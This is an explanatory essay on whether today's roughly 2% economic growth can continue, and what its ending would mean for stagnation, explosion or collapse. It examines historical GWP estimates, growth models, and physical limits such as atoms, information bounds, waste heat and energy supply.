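# Can an unprecedented century be forecast? The argument that growth cannot go on, and what it says about stagnation, explosion and collapse

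## What does it mean to say that growth cannot go on?

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and most planning for the future relies on growth continuing at about that pace. The limits argument starts from the observation that this pace cannot last for ever, because growth at a constant percentage rate must reach a physical limit in finite time. People who make this argument disagree about what will end the present pace and how soon.

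The best-known recent version of the argument is *This Can't Go On* (2021) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It plots the same data on world output twice. The first chart starts in 1950 and has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The line looks close to straight, so it is easy to extend. The second chart starts in 5000 BC, and the period since 1950 takes up only the last one per cent of it. The line rises very slowly for most of its length and then turns nearly vertical at the right-hand edge, and there is no single obvious way to extend it.

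Both charts plot gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts GWP at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, which was twice its level in 2000. Doubling in 19 years means growing about 3.7% a year. The paper's figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion. If output had grown at a steady rate from then until 2019, it would have grown about 0.09% a year and doubled roughly every 780 years.

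Karnofsky uses a growth rate of 2% a year, his estimate for economies at the technological frontier. The recent world figure is higher because it includes poorer countries such as China, which are catching up by adopting existing technology. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years.

### Three shapes of growth

Three simple laws of growth recur in this debate, each with a different assumption about the growth rate. Here $Y$ is output and $t$ is time in years.

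Exponential growth has a fixed rate $g$:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = g, \qquad Y(t) = Y_0 e^{gt}$$

The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, about 35 years when $g$ is 2%, and it never changes.

Hyperbolic growth has a rate that rises with size:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{b}, \qquad b > 0$$

When $b = 1$, the solution is $Y(t) = Y_0/(1 - g_0 t)$, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. An economy that starts at 2% annual growth doubles in 25 years, when its growth rate reaches 4%. It doubles again in 12.5 years and again in 6.25. The intervals keep halving and add up to 50 years, so the curve reaches infinity in year 50. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *1960* (2019) plots economic history with the doubling time on the vertical axis, so infinite growth appears where the doubling time reaches zero. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman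 noted that any positive exponent $b$ makes output infinite at a finite date. He estimated an exponent of about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so the total time is still finite.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, $K$:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{Y}{K}\right), \qquad Y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K - Y_0}{Y_0}e^{-rt}}$$

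The curve is S-shaped. With $r$ at 2% and a ceiling of 1,000, an economy of size 100 grows at 1.8% a year, one of 500 at 1%, and one of 900 at 0.2%.

| Year | Exponential (2%) | Hyperbolic (2% at the start, $b = 1$) | Logistic ($r$ = 2%, ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 165 | 200 | 155 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 198 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 228 |
| 100 | 739 | past infinity | 451 |
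| 300 | about 40,000 | past infinity | 978 |

The table makes the logistic and exponential curves look easy to tell apart because its ceiling is so close. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting size, the curves would differ by only about 0.3% after seventy years, about the span of the chart that begins in 1950. No economic statistics are good enough to detect that. So we would see the same near-straight line since 1950 whether growth were going to continue for millennia or were on the lower part of an S-curve.

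### Where the ancient numbers come from

Nobody kept national accounts in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate early GWP by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at output per person. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 per person per year, a standard estimate of bare subsistence.

Much of the long-run work draws on a series by the economist Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) took his population figures from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*: about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 6 billion at the time of writing. Income per person was harder to estimate, because the economic historian Angus Maddison's world estimates began only in 1820. A reprint of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), explains how DeLong estimated earlier incomes.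 Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. DeLong used this relationship to estimate income from population growth. From 5000 BC to 1345 population grew by about 0.07% a year, while a well-fed preindustrial population can grow by 2.5%, so he inferred that most people lived barely above subsistence. He acknowledged that this meant making up data "out of thin air". Skeletons provide some independent support: adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today, which suggests severe malnutrition.

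The underlying population estimates are also weak. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared six population datasets and called the quality of all of them "surprisingly poor". His preferred dataset, HYDE, has error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE, and its compilers set those margins partly by judgement.

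Agreement between datasets is also weak evidence of their accuracy. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, traced many of them, including HYDE and Maddison's, to a single atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. He argued that the atlas's numbers for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones even defended one world total by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. Anyone who fits a growth law to such numbers will partly recover the assumptions of the people who produced them.

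Uncertainty about early output barely affects the claim that modern growth is extraordinarily fast. If output in 10,000 BCE was ten times the usual estimate, the average growth rate since then drops from about 0.09% a year to 0.07%, and modern growth of 2% is still far faster. The uncertainty matters more for the path growth took in between. Hanson (2000) fitted a long series of world output with a sum of four exponentials, and his average error of under 2% was smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Because separate exponentials fit that well, the record only weakly supports the idea of one smooth acceleration.

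### The steps of the argument

Karnofsky's reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Growth of a few per cent a year is very unusual. It has lasted a couple of hundred years, out of thousands of years of civilisation.
2. It cannot last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, output 8,200 years from now would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times today's, which is several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.
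3. So the rate has to change at some point. Growth may slow towards zero without a catastrophe (stagnation). It may become many times faster before it meets the limits (explosion). Or a catastrophe may cut output so far that the world never regains today's growth (collapse), with human extinction as the extreme case.
4. People who think about the future should therefore be ready for stagnation, explosion and collapse, and not only for more of the same.

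A common threshold for explosive growth is GWP growth of 30% a year or more, which doubles GWP about every two years and eight months. Explosive growth would reach the same limit sooner, and output would then have to level off or fall, as it would after slower growth. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within about 20 years.

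He does not claim that the list is complete. "Or maybe something else will happen," he adds, and his long chart includes a zigzag line for a future in which growth keeps reversing. Physical limits restrict the long-run average growth rate but not the order of events, so such a world could have many fast-growing centuries if enough shrinking ones came in between.

Readers can draw two conclusions from the essay, which need separate support. The modest one, step 4, is that we should be ready. It follows fairly directly from the earlier steps, since anyone who accepts that a pattern must end should think about how. The stronger one is that this century in particular is likely to be decisive. Karnofsky words this claim carefully, calling this "a quite remarkable century, with some chance of being the most remarkable". He reasons that if growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries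 or so, this century will probably rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time.

That is striking, but it would be equally true of the next century if growth held up. Steps 1 to 3 are consistent with 2% growth for another thousand years and a slow fade afterwards. The stronger conclusion requires evidence about timing, for instance that growth inherently tends to speed up, that a technology able to drive an explosion is close, or that some particular danger could end civilisation within decades. Karnofsky thinks such evidence exists. He points to the acceleration on his long chart and to a similar bunching of discoveries. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of science, 553 of 654 pages deal with the years after 1500, though Karnofsky concedes that reference books favour the recent past.

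### From Malthus to Stein

Economists have made this kind of argument for more than two hundred years. In the 1807 edition of his *Essay on Population*, Malthus claimed that unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while the food supply can at best grow by a fixed amount in each such period. If both start at 1 and food gains one unit every twenty-five years, then after two centuries population has grown to 256 and food to 9. Something must therefore hold population down, and Malthus thought that it was already doing so.

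Malthus described the world before him well. Living standards had stayed near subsistence for millennia because extra output turned into extra people. But his argument failed as a guide to the next two centuries, when output per head rose severalfold and families in most of the world became smaller. His mathematics was sound, since an exponential does overtake a straight line, but technology could move the limit he had chosen. The modern argument uses the number of atoms to set a limit that technology will not easily shift, but that limit is thousands of years away.

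In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill wrote that the increase of wealth "is not boundless" and that a stationary state lies at the end of it. He thought the richest countries were always on the verge of that state but had not reached it because "the goal itself flies before us". He said that improvements in the productive arts and the flow of capital into less developed regions kept delaying it. These two causes correspond closely to the frontier growth and the catch-up growth that Karnofsky separates when he chooses his 2%. Mill expected a stationary economy to be, on the whole, a considerable improvement, with wealth better shared and no end to moral and social progress, so stagnation in this sense need not mean decline.

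Herbert Stein, an American economist who had chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, put the idea most briefly: "if something cannot go on forever it will stop." According to the editor's note to Heller's *Address on Public Policy and the American Economy* (1986), Stein said this at a symposium in Washington in January 1986, and had published an earlier version in a *Wall Street Journal* article about foreign debt in May 1985. The remark is nearly a tautology, but it is useful because it reminds people who call a trend unsustainable that they have predicted its end. It does not specify when or how the trend will end.

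### Why growth sped up at all

We can't say when or how growth will end without an account of what causes it. The usual account of the long acceleration is a feedback loop, which *A note on historical economic growth*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas". The loop depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, which economists call nonrivalry. Any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing, for example, while only one at a time can use a particular plough. One discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, so a larger population, with more people to make discoveries, improves technology faster for everybody.

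Kremer turned this into a model by adding Malthus's assumption that people multiply until food runs short. Technology $A$ then determines the population $P$ that can live, and each 1% rise in $A$ brings a fixed percentage rise in $P$. If every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $P$. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic law with $b = 1$. Kremer's tests supported the prediction for most of history, though they used population figures of the kind Guinnane attacks. He also compared societies without technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change. I find this better evidence, but only because it does not depend on the shape of one doubtful curve. It also needs estimates of early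 populations.

Modern models put the number of researchers where Kremer had the whole population. In what follows, the ideas equation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $c$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort: if it is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

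The growth that the equation implies depends on what happens to $L$. Suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and that technology starts out improving by 2% a year.

- If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth fades. The rate is down to 1% after 50 years, when technology has doubled, and to 0.5% after 150 years, when it has quadrupled.
- If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology keeps growing by 2% a year. In general the steady rate is $\lambda n/\beta$, where $n$ is the growth rate of $L$.
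- If better technology itself brings more researchers, so that $L$ rises in proportion to $A^{\varphi}$, the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda\varphi - \beta}$. Growth is then hyperbolic whenever $\lambda\varphi$ is greater than $\beta$.

One equation can produce stagnation, steady growth or explosion. Roodman illustrates the explosive case with an economy that reinvests its output in everything, including technology. Labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 unit, and so does output. After one generation all four have doubled and output has quadrupled, because twice the labour, capital and skills are used with twice the technology. Output reaches 36 after the second generation and 1,764 after the third. Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, still a textbook standard, avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the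 economy affects.

For most of history, greater output led to larger populations. This link has weakened with the demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates fall as countries grow richer, because extra wealth no longer leads people to have more children. Karnofsky suggests that the loop could be restored by technologies that do the work of additional minds, such as digital copies of people or sufficiently advanced AI.

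### Projection and forecast

A projection is a calculation of what follows if a pattern continues. It becomes a forecast when someone also claims that the pattern will continue. The figure of $3 \times 10^{70}$ is a projection that nobody offers as a forecast; it is meant to show that 2% growth for 8,200 years gives an absurd result. The dotted line that extends the 1950 chart is also a projection, and it becomes a forecast when a government plans its pensions around it.

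Curves that run to infinity need the same care. Roodman's fitted curve does so around the middle of this century, but he predicts an economic explosion only "if the patterns of long-term history continue". They may not be continuing. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that simple extrapolation of the long record suggests massive increases in the growth rate over the coming century, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind that trend. A forecaster gets steady growth from data that start in 1950 and an explosion from data that start in 5000 BC. Choosing between these forecasts requires a view about what drives growth, such as whether the number of researchers will keep rising and how fast ideas are getting harder to find.

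## How long could today's growth physically last?

Karnofsky's claim that growth of 2% a year cannot last another 10,000 years relies on a count of the atoms in the galaxy. Other authors consider nearer limits, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth and the heat the planet can radiate into space, and most of them calculate that growth would reach these limits in centuries rather than millennia. The arithmetic is much the same in every case, but the authors disagree about what has to grow along with output: the matter people use, the energy they use, or neither.

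### The atoms calculation

Karnofsky compares 8,200 years of growth with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He estimated that number by dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. This gives about $5 \times 10^{69}$, which he rounded up to $10^{70}$.

The count is too high, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which does not consist of atoms. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), a preprint on physical limits, the philosopher Anders Sandberg and the policy researcher David Manheim put the galaxy's mass at 1.5 trillion Suns and the share of ordinary matter at about 6.5%, which implies roughly $10^{68}$ atoms. Most of these atoms also could not be reached in time, since a ship that left today at the speed of light would have covered only 8,200 light-years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years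 across.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar calculation twelve years before Karnofsky, in his blog post *Limits To Growth* (2009). He supposed that the world economy keeps doubling about every fifteen years for 10,000 years, which would multiply output by $10^{200}$. With ten billion people at the start and $10^{70}$ atoms within a million light-years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of $10^{140}$ people at today's standard of living, one person at a standard $10^{140}$ times higher, or some mix of the two. Much slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would grow by a factor of $10^{3010}$.

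### From a limit to a date

Output that starts at $Y_0$ and grows at a rate $g$ reaches a limit $L$ after $t$ years, when $Y_0(1+g)^t = L$. Taking logarithms gives the number of years left:

$$t = \frac{\ln(L/Y_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 2% growth, the denominator is 0.0198. Making the limit ten times larger adds $\ln 10$, or 2.303, to the numerator. Each tenfold increase in the limit therefore allows only 2.303/0.0198, or about 116, more years of growth.

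| Limit, as a multiple of today's output | Years left at 1% | Years left at 2% | Years left at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{3}$ | 694 | 349 | 26 |
| $10^{10}$ | 2,314 | 1,163 | 88 |
| $10^{70}$ | 16,198 | 8,140 | 614 |
| $10^{80}$ | 18,512 | 9,302 | 702 |
| $10^{100}$ | 23,140 | 11,628 | 878 |

This is why a rough estimate of the limit is enough. If Karnofsky's limit is a million times too high, correcting it shortens the time left by about 700 years out of 8,140. Replacing his $10^{70}$ atoms with $10^{68}$ shortens it by about 230 years. The growth rate matters far more, because halving it roughly doubles the time left.

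The formula assumes that output has a limit and that this limit is some fixed multiple of today's output. A limit on matter limits output only if the value people can get from each piece of matter is also limited.

### Does more value need more matter?

Hanson's post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks there may be no such ceiling. "Economics is about value, not matter," Caplan wrote. He expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason why growth of 1%, or even 10%, could not then continue forever inside simulations. In his view, everyone could rule a private utopia, and the simulation would be worth having even if it were not accurate down to the last atom.

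Readers of Karnofsky's essay raised similar doubts. Some found it odd to compare an amount of money with a number of atoms, since the size of a dollar is arbitrary. But the calculation uses today's whole economy as its unit, so it would come out the same in any currency. A harder objection was that one enormous digital mind might have far more welfare than a million small ones that together used the same amount of computation. We could then infer little from the number of atoms about how much welfare they could support.

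Hanson answered Caplan with a hypothetical gamble. A risk-averse person lives at bare subsistence, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of income. They can either take today's average living standard, twenty times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, they receive a living standard $10^{140}$ times subsistence; otherwise they stay at subsistence. The chance of winning is only 1 in $10^{69}$, but the square root of $10^{140}$ is $10^{70}$, so rolling gives the higher expected satisfaction and the person should roll. Hanson doubted that any experience could be good enough for a human being to want that bet.

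The gamble is less decisive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Economists often assume that it rises with the logarithm, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The sure offer is then worth $\ln 20$, about 3, and the fantastic life is worth $\ln 10^{140}$, about 322, so the person would roll two dice but not three. The fantastic life would be about a hundred times as great an improvement as the move from subsistence to today's average. That is still hard to picture, but it is far less absurd than a life worth a chance of 1 in $10^{69}$.

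Caplan replied that the sole inhabitant of a universe with a perfect virtual reality machine would be a god, and asked why we should not call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson responded that a person who placed infinite value on it would risk half of an ordinary income for any chance of being a god, however small. They would also live on half that income for most of their life in return for the briefest moment in the simulation. Hanson did not think real people would do either.

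Karnofsky later defended the atoms calculation at more length in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He concedes that a single experience could in principle be worth $10^{71}$ times the world's current annual output. But a risk-neutral person who valued their life at about one year of that output would then accept almost certain death for a 1 in $10^{71}$ chance of the experience. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the bet, they would probably all die.

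Karnofsky then imagined the most valuable galaxy he could. Suppose that the best second of your life was worth as much as a year of world output, that a "perfect year" consisted entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having a perfect year. He calculated that 2% growth would reach this level after 9,150 years. He used $3 \times 10^8$ seconds in a year, but a year has only about $3 \times 10^7$. Correcting this makes the date about a century earlier, a little over 9,000 years from now, and does not affect his argument. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to be some 20 billion times better than perfect. He asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries, though he adds that he never meant the calculation to prove this impossible.

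Karnofsky assumes throughout that growth is "really real", meaning that whatever is valuable about output rises by 2% a year. Official statistics measure something slightly different, because statisticians compare each year's output with the next at roughly current prices and then multiply the yearly changes together. After thousands of years the product could be $10^{70}$, although nobody who knew both worlds would say the later one was $10^{70}$ times better. So the calculation does not rule out measured output continuing to grow after people's lives have almost stopped improving.

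### A ceiling on value itself

Sandberg and Manheim tried to settle the matter with physics. They first treated growth as a return on an investment. If humanity invested the present value of all its production and then turned the whole Milky Way into something valuable, what annual return would it earn over 100,000 years? Steady growth of 2% would multiply output by $10^{860}$ in that time, and they could not get anywhere close:

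- Converting the galaxy into plutonium, at its current price, gives a return of 0.075% a year.
- Converting it into people who each produce a million dollars a year gives 0.08%.
- If each of those people produced as much as the whole world does now, the return would be 0.1%.
- If each produced $10^{100}$ dollars a year, it would be 0.3%, or about 0.5% if they settled the galaxy in 60,000 years.

The last case has no physical basis at all, but it shows again how little the assumptions matter once they pass through a logarithm.

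They also point out that the speed of light rules out exponential growth in the supply of matter. A civilisation expanding at light speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so its supply of matter grows at a rate of $3/t$. That is 2% a year after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. Economic growth any faster than that would have to come from getting more value from the same matter.

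Sandberg and Manheim argue that people cannot keep finding better ways to use matter forever, because a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. They cite the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on the information inside a sphere that is proportional to its radius times its energy. For the Milky Way, the limit is $2.5 \times 10^{106}$ bits. A finite number of bits can be in only finitely many states, so any being made of matter can rank only finitely many outcomes. The argument also covers people who claim to value one thing infinitely more than another, such as staying alive over eating bananas. If only finitely many bananas can exist, giving life a large enough finite value will rank it above all of them.

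Critics could argue that the physics is wrong, and the two authors admit that they cannot rule this out. They reply that new theories have usually added restrictions rather than removed them. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, forbid things that Newton's physics allowed.

The argument gives good reason to think that value is finite, but it does not show that growth must end within 10,000 years. One extra bit doubles the number of states a memory can be in. If value rose in proportion to that number, each extra bit would allow one more doubling of value, which takes 35 years at 2% growth, and the galaxy's $2.5 \times 10^{106}$ bits would allow about $10^{108}$ years of growth. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that anyone's idea of value consists only of storing enormous numbers, and they are surely right. Still, the gap between 8,200 years and $10^{108}$ years comes entirely from an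 assumption about how value relates to matter. The 8,200-year limit is convincing for creatures who enjoy roughly what humans enjoy, so it depends on psychology as much as on physics.

### Heat and sunlight on Earth

Limits on energy give much earlier dates, at least for an economy that stays on this planet. In a 2022 journal comment, *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year. That is close to the world average over the past century, and it conveniently multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. Starting from today's 18 trillion watts, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in just over 400 years and the entire output of the Sun in 1,300.

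A planet that used that much energy would also be too hot. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet warms until outgoing radiation matches what comes in. Murphy's formula for the surface temperature $T$ is

$$T = \left(\frac{F(1-\alpha) + p_0 e^{r(t-t_0)}}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4} + \Delta T$$

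Here $F$ is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and $\alpha$ is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.29. The term $p_0$ is human energy use in the year 2000, about 0.1 watts for each square metre of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, and energy use grows from that level at the rate $r$. The 4 appears because Earth's surface has four times the area of that disc, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The last term adds 33 degrees for the natural greenhouse effect.

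Waste heat hardly matters at present. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's whole surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. If energy use grows at 2.3% a year, the formula gives only about 0.7°C of surface warming from waste heat by 2200, but six or seven degrees by 2300 and around fifty by 2400, with water boiling at the surface about thirty years after that.

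Switching to cleaner fuels would not remove the problem, because fusion and fission release heat just as coal does. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that the extra heat comes only from light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, each watt the panel absorbs adds about 0.22 watts of heat. But solar power on Earth is limited by the sunlight that arrives, and energy use growing at 2.3% a year would exceed that limit at about the time that heat from other energy sources would boil the oceans.

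Efficiency has similarly little effect. Cutting the heat from each unit of energy by a factor of ten would delay the date by a century at Murphy's growth rate. At 1% growth, it would add 230 years to the roughly 1,000 that Balbi and Lingam estimate before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Energy use may grow more slowly. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that heat from human energy use would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun within two hundred years if energy use kept growing at its current rate. His date implies growth of close to 5% a year, but the average since the mid-1960s has been about 2%. The projected deadline is therefore more than twice as far away now as it was when he wrote. Murphy calls his own numbers an illustration of absurdity, not a prediction. He expects energy use to peak as fossil fuels run down, possibly within decades and long before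 waste heat becomes a problem.

### Can output outgrow energy?

A limit on energy limits output only if output cannot keep growing without more energy. Economists call it decoupling when output grows faster than the energy or materials it uses, and some decoupling is already happening. World output has grown by about 3% a year while energy use has grown by 2%, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year.

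Murphy gives two reasons why this cannot continue forever. The first is that efficiency has physical limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their energy into motion. LED lamps produce about a third of the light theoretically possible from the same power, and at the historical pace of improvement they would reach the limit before 2100.

His second reason concerns prices, and it applies even to services that use almost no energy. Suppose food, energy and materials make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and total output keeps growing at 2.3% a year. Their share of output falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. The things people need to stay alive would become almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that the share of spending on physical goods must settle at some minimum,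 which limits the size of the whole economy. In his illustration the minimum is 25%, so output can double only once after physical growth stops, which takes about thirty years.

However, he has no way of estimating the minimum. If it were 1% instead of 25%, output could grow fiftyfold, which would take about 170 years. Some vital things in fixed supply, like air, are free because there is more than enough for everyone. His argument works if physical goods stay scarce, for instance because rich people want ever more land and travel, but fails if people eventually have as much as they want. Still, the argument makes Caplan's position harder to defend, because someone whose living standard is $10^{140}$ times subsistence can by definition buy subsistence with one part in $10^{140}$ of their income, and no scarce good could be that cheap.

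In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), the geophysicist Dorian Abbot and the economist and lawyer Anup Malani accuse Murphy of a "category error" for applying physical arguments to output, which is not a physical quantity. For example, a new pill that prevents dementia adds a great deal of value and uses hardly any extra energy. That is true, but it does not answer Murphy's argument about prices, in which he accepts that much of the economy needs few resources.

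Their evidence on decoupling is mixed. They tracked eighteen resources, mostly since the 1960s, and world use of all eighteen increased. Land shows the most progress, with output per unit of land rising by 3.85% a year while the amount of land in use barely grew. Use of aluminium and lithium grew faster than output.

More usefully, they split the growth of power use (energy used per unit of time) into three parts:

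$$g_{\text{power}} = g_{\text{population}} + g_{\text{income per person}} - g_{\text{efficiency}}$$

Between 1965 and 2020, power use grew by 2.07% a year. Population growth contributed 1.54% and growth in income per person 1.73%, while improvements in efficiency (output per unit of energy) offset 1.2%. If population were constant and the other two rates stayed the same, power use would grow by only 0.53% a year. With a constant population, income per person could grow by 1.2% a year without any increase in power use, for as long as efficiency kept improving at its past rate.

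If power use grows more slowly, it takes much longer to reach the heat limit. Abbot and Malani use a stricter limit than boiling, the runaway greenhouse, in which a warming planet can no longer shed its heat. Climate models suggest this would happen if Earth received between 10% and 21% more sunlight. At Murphy's 2.3% growth, waste heat would have the same effect in about 300 years. At 0.53% growth, Abbot and Malani's formula gives 1,300 to 1,400 years, although they quote a rounder 1,500 to 2,000.

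### When innovation slows

The calculation so far treats improvements in efficiency as given. Abbot and Malani therefore built a second model in which technology follows the ideas equation, with the working population in place of researchers and $\lambda$ set to 1. They hold the growth of output, capital and the working population at past rates, and calculate how much power the economy would need as technology improves. The answer depends almost entirely on $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

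| Value of $\beta$ | When power use reaches the heat limit |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | in less than 100 years |
| 1.1 | in less than 200 years |
| 1.045 | in about 300 years |
| 1 | after more than 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | never |

The value 1.045 reproduces past growth in technology. Abbot and Malani based their range on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Its estimates for different industries run from 0.9 to 7.2, with a median of 2.5. So "never" comes from the most optimistic end of the evidence, and most of the range gives dates earlier than Murphy's.

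The early dates are little cause for worry, because they result from holding output growth fixed. In the model, power accounts for only about 2% of inputs' contribution to output, so a 1% increase in power raises output by just 0.02%. If technology improves too slowly and output still has to grow on schedule, power has to make up the difference, and each tenth of a percentage point off the growth of technology adds five percentage points to the growth of power use. In a real economy, firms would not pay for 5% more power to get 0.1% more output, so growth would slow down instead. A high $\beta$ is therefore evidence for stagnation rather than for an overheated planet.

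The answer "never" needs a similar correction because it depends on the working population continuing to grow at its past rate. Abbot and Malani calculate that if population grew 1% a year, human body heat would reach the limit in 1,400 years. They take an infinite answer to mean only that heat does not restrict growth for at least a thousand years. That reading is reasonable, and it shows that Murphy's figure of 400 years depends on efficiency and population continuing to change as they did in the twentieth century.

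Waste heat would also damage the economy and slow its growth before the oceans boiled. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) adds this effect to a standard growth model. In the model, technology improves by 1.9% a year, heat damages both output and technological progress, and the heat released per unit of output falls at a steady rate, 0.4% a year in the main case. If that rate is below 1.9%, temperatures rise until the damage slows economic growth to the same rate, so the economy in the main case ends up growing at 0.4% a year. If heat per unit of output never fell, output would eventually stop growing but would not collapse.

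This long-run result is more reliable than their timetable. They estimate that waste heat will leave output per person 19% lower in 2200 and 98% lower in 2500 than it would be without damage. But in their model waste heat warms the planet by one to two degrees by 2100, while Murphy's formula gives a few hundredths of a degree for the same growth in energy use. They based their temperature equation on his but left out the separate greenhouse term and scaled waste heat to match today's temperature, which may explain the difference. The damage in their model therefore probably comes centuries too early. They also acknowledge that people in the model never react, whereas in reality mounting losses would make inventions that reduce waste heat very profitable.

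### Moving industry off Earth

Abbot and Malani set aside the large possibility of moving power generation and heavy industry into space. This would lift the limit even if the human population stayed on Earth, because waste heat matters only if people release it here. Beaming the power to Earth would not help, since nearly all of it would still turn into heat here. People would have to use the energy in space and bring home only the products.

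In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) examine the limits beyond that point. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. The time to each limit is $t = k/r$, where $r$ is the growth rate of energy demand and $k$ is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by current demand. This is the years-left formula for continuous growth. The dates below follow from their figures, with $r$ set to 2.14%, the average growth rate of energy use since 1964.

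| Limit | Years at 2.14% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 420 | 60 |
| All the fusion fuel (deuterium) in the oceans | 940 | 150 |
| The entire output of the Sun | 1,430 | 200 |

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as Earth receives. Capturing all of it with a Dyson swarm, a vast array of orbiting collectors, would extend growth by only about a thousand years. The ocean fuel would outlast the sunlight limit by centuries, but burning it on Earth at that pace would overheat the planet before the fuel ran out.

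The 15% column uses the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so total demand could not grow that fast until AI made up most of it. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to match all other electricity use by about 2050, though the growth rates they quote put the date nearer 2060. The column projects a few years' growth over more than a century, and it mainly shows how strongly the dates depend on $r$.

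Once a civilisation uses all the Sun's output, it needs other stars to keep growing, and the speed of light limits how fast it can reach them. The energy available to it grows with the volume of space it occupies, so growth at a rate $r$ requires the radius to grow at $r/3$. The edge of a sphere of radius $X$ must then move outwards at $rX/3$, which reaches the speed of light when $X$ is $3/r$ light-years. At 2.14% growth that is 140 light-years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy. Murphy calculates that humanity would be using the output of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years after it was using all of the Sun's, but he notes that light takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy. A civilisation 140 light-years in radius could still expand, but its energy supply would grow by a smaller percentage each year, and its output could keep rising by 2% a year only if people kept getting more value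 from each unit of energy.

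## What does a distant limit tell us about this century?

At today's growth rates, even the nearest of these physical limits is about three centuries away, and the limit set by atoms is 8,200 years away. Karnofsky still thinks the present pace could end within the next hundred years. The limits alone cannot support that view, because they give the latest date by which growth must change but not the probability that it changes earlier. A forecaster has to assume that probability, and assumptions that look reasonable put the chance of the present pace ending within a century anywhere from about 1% to more than half.

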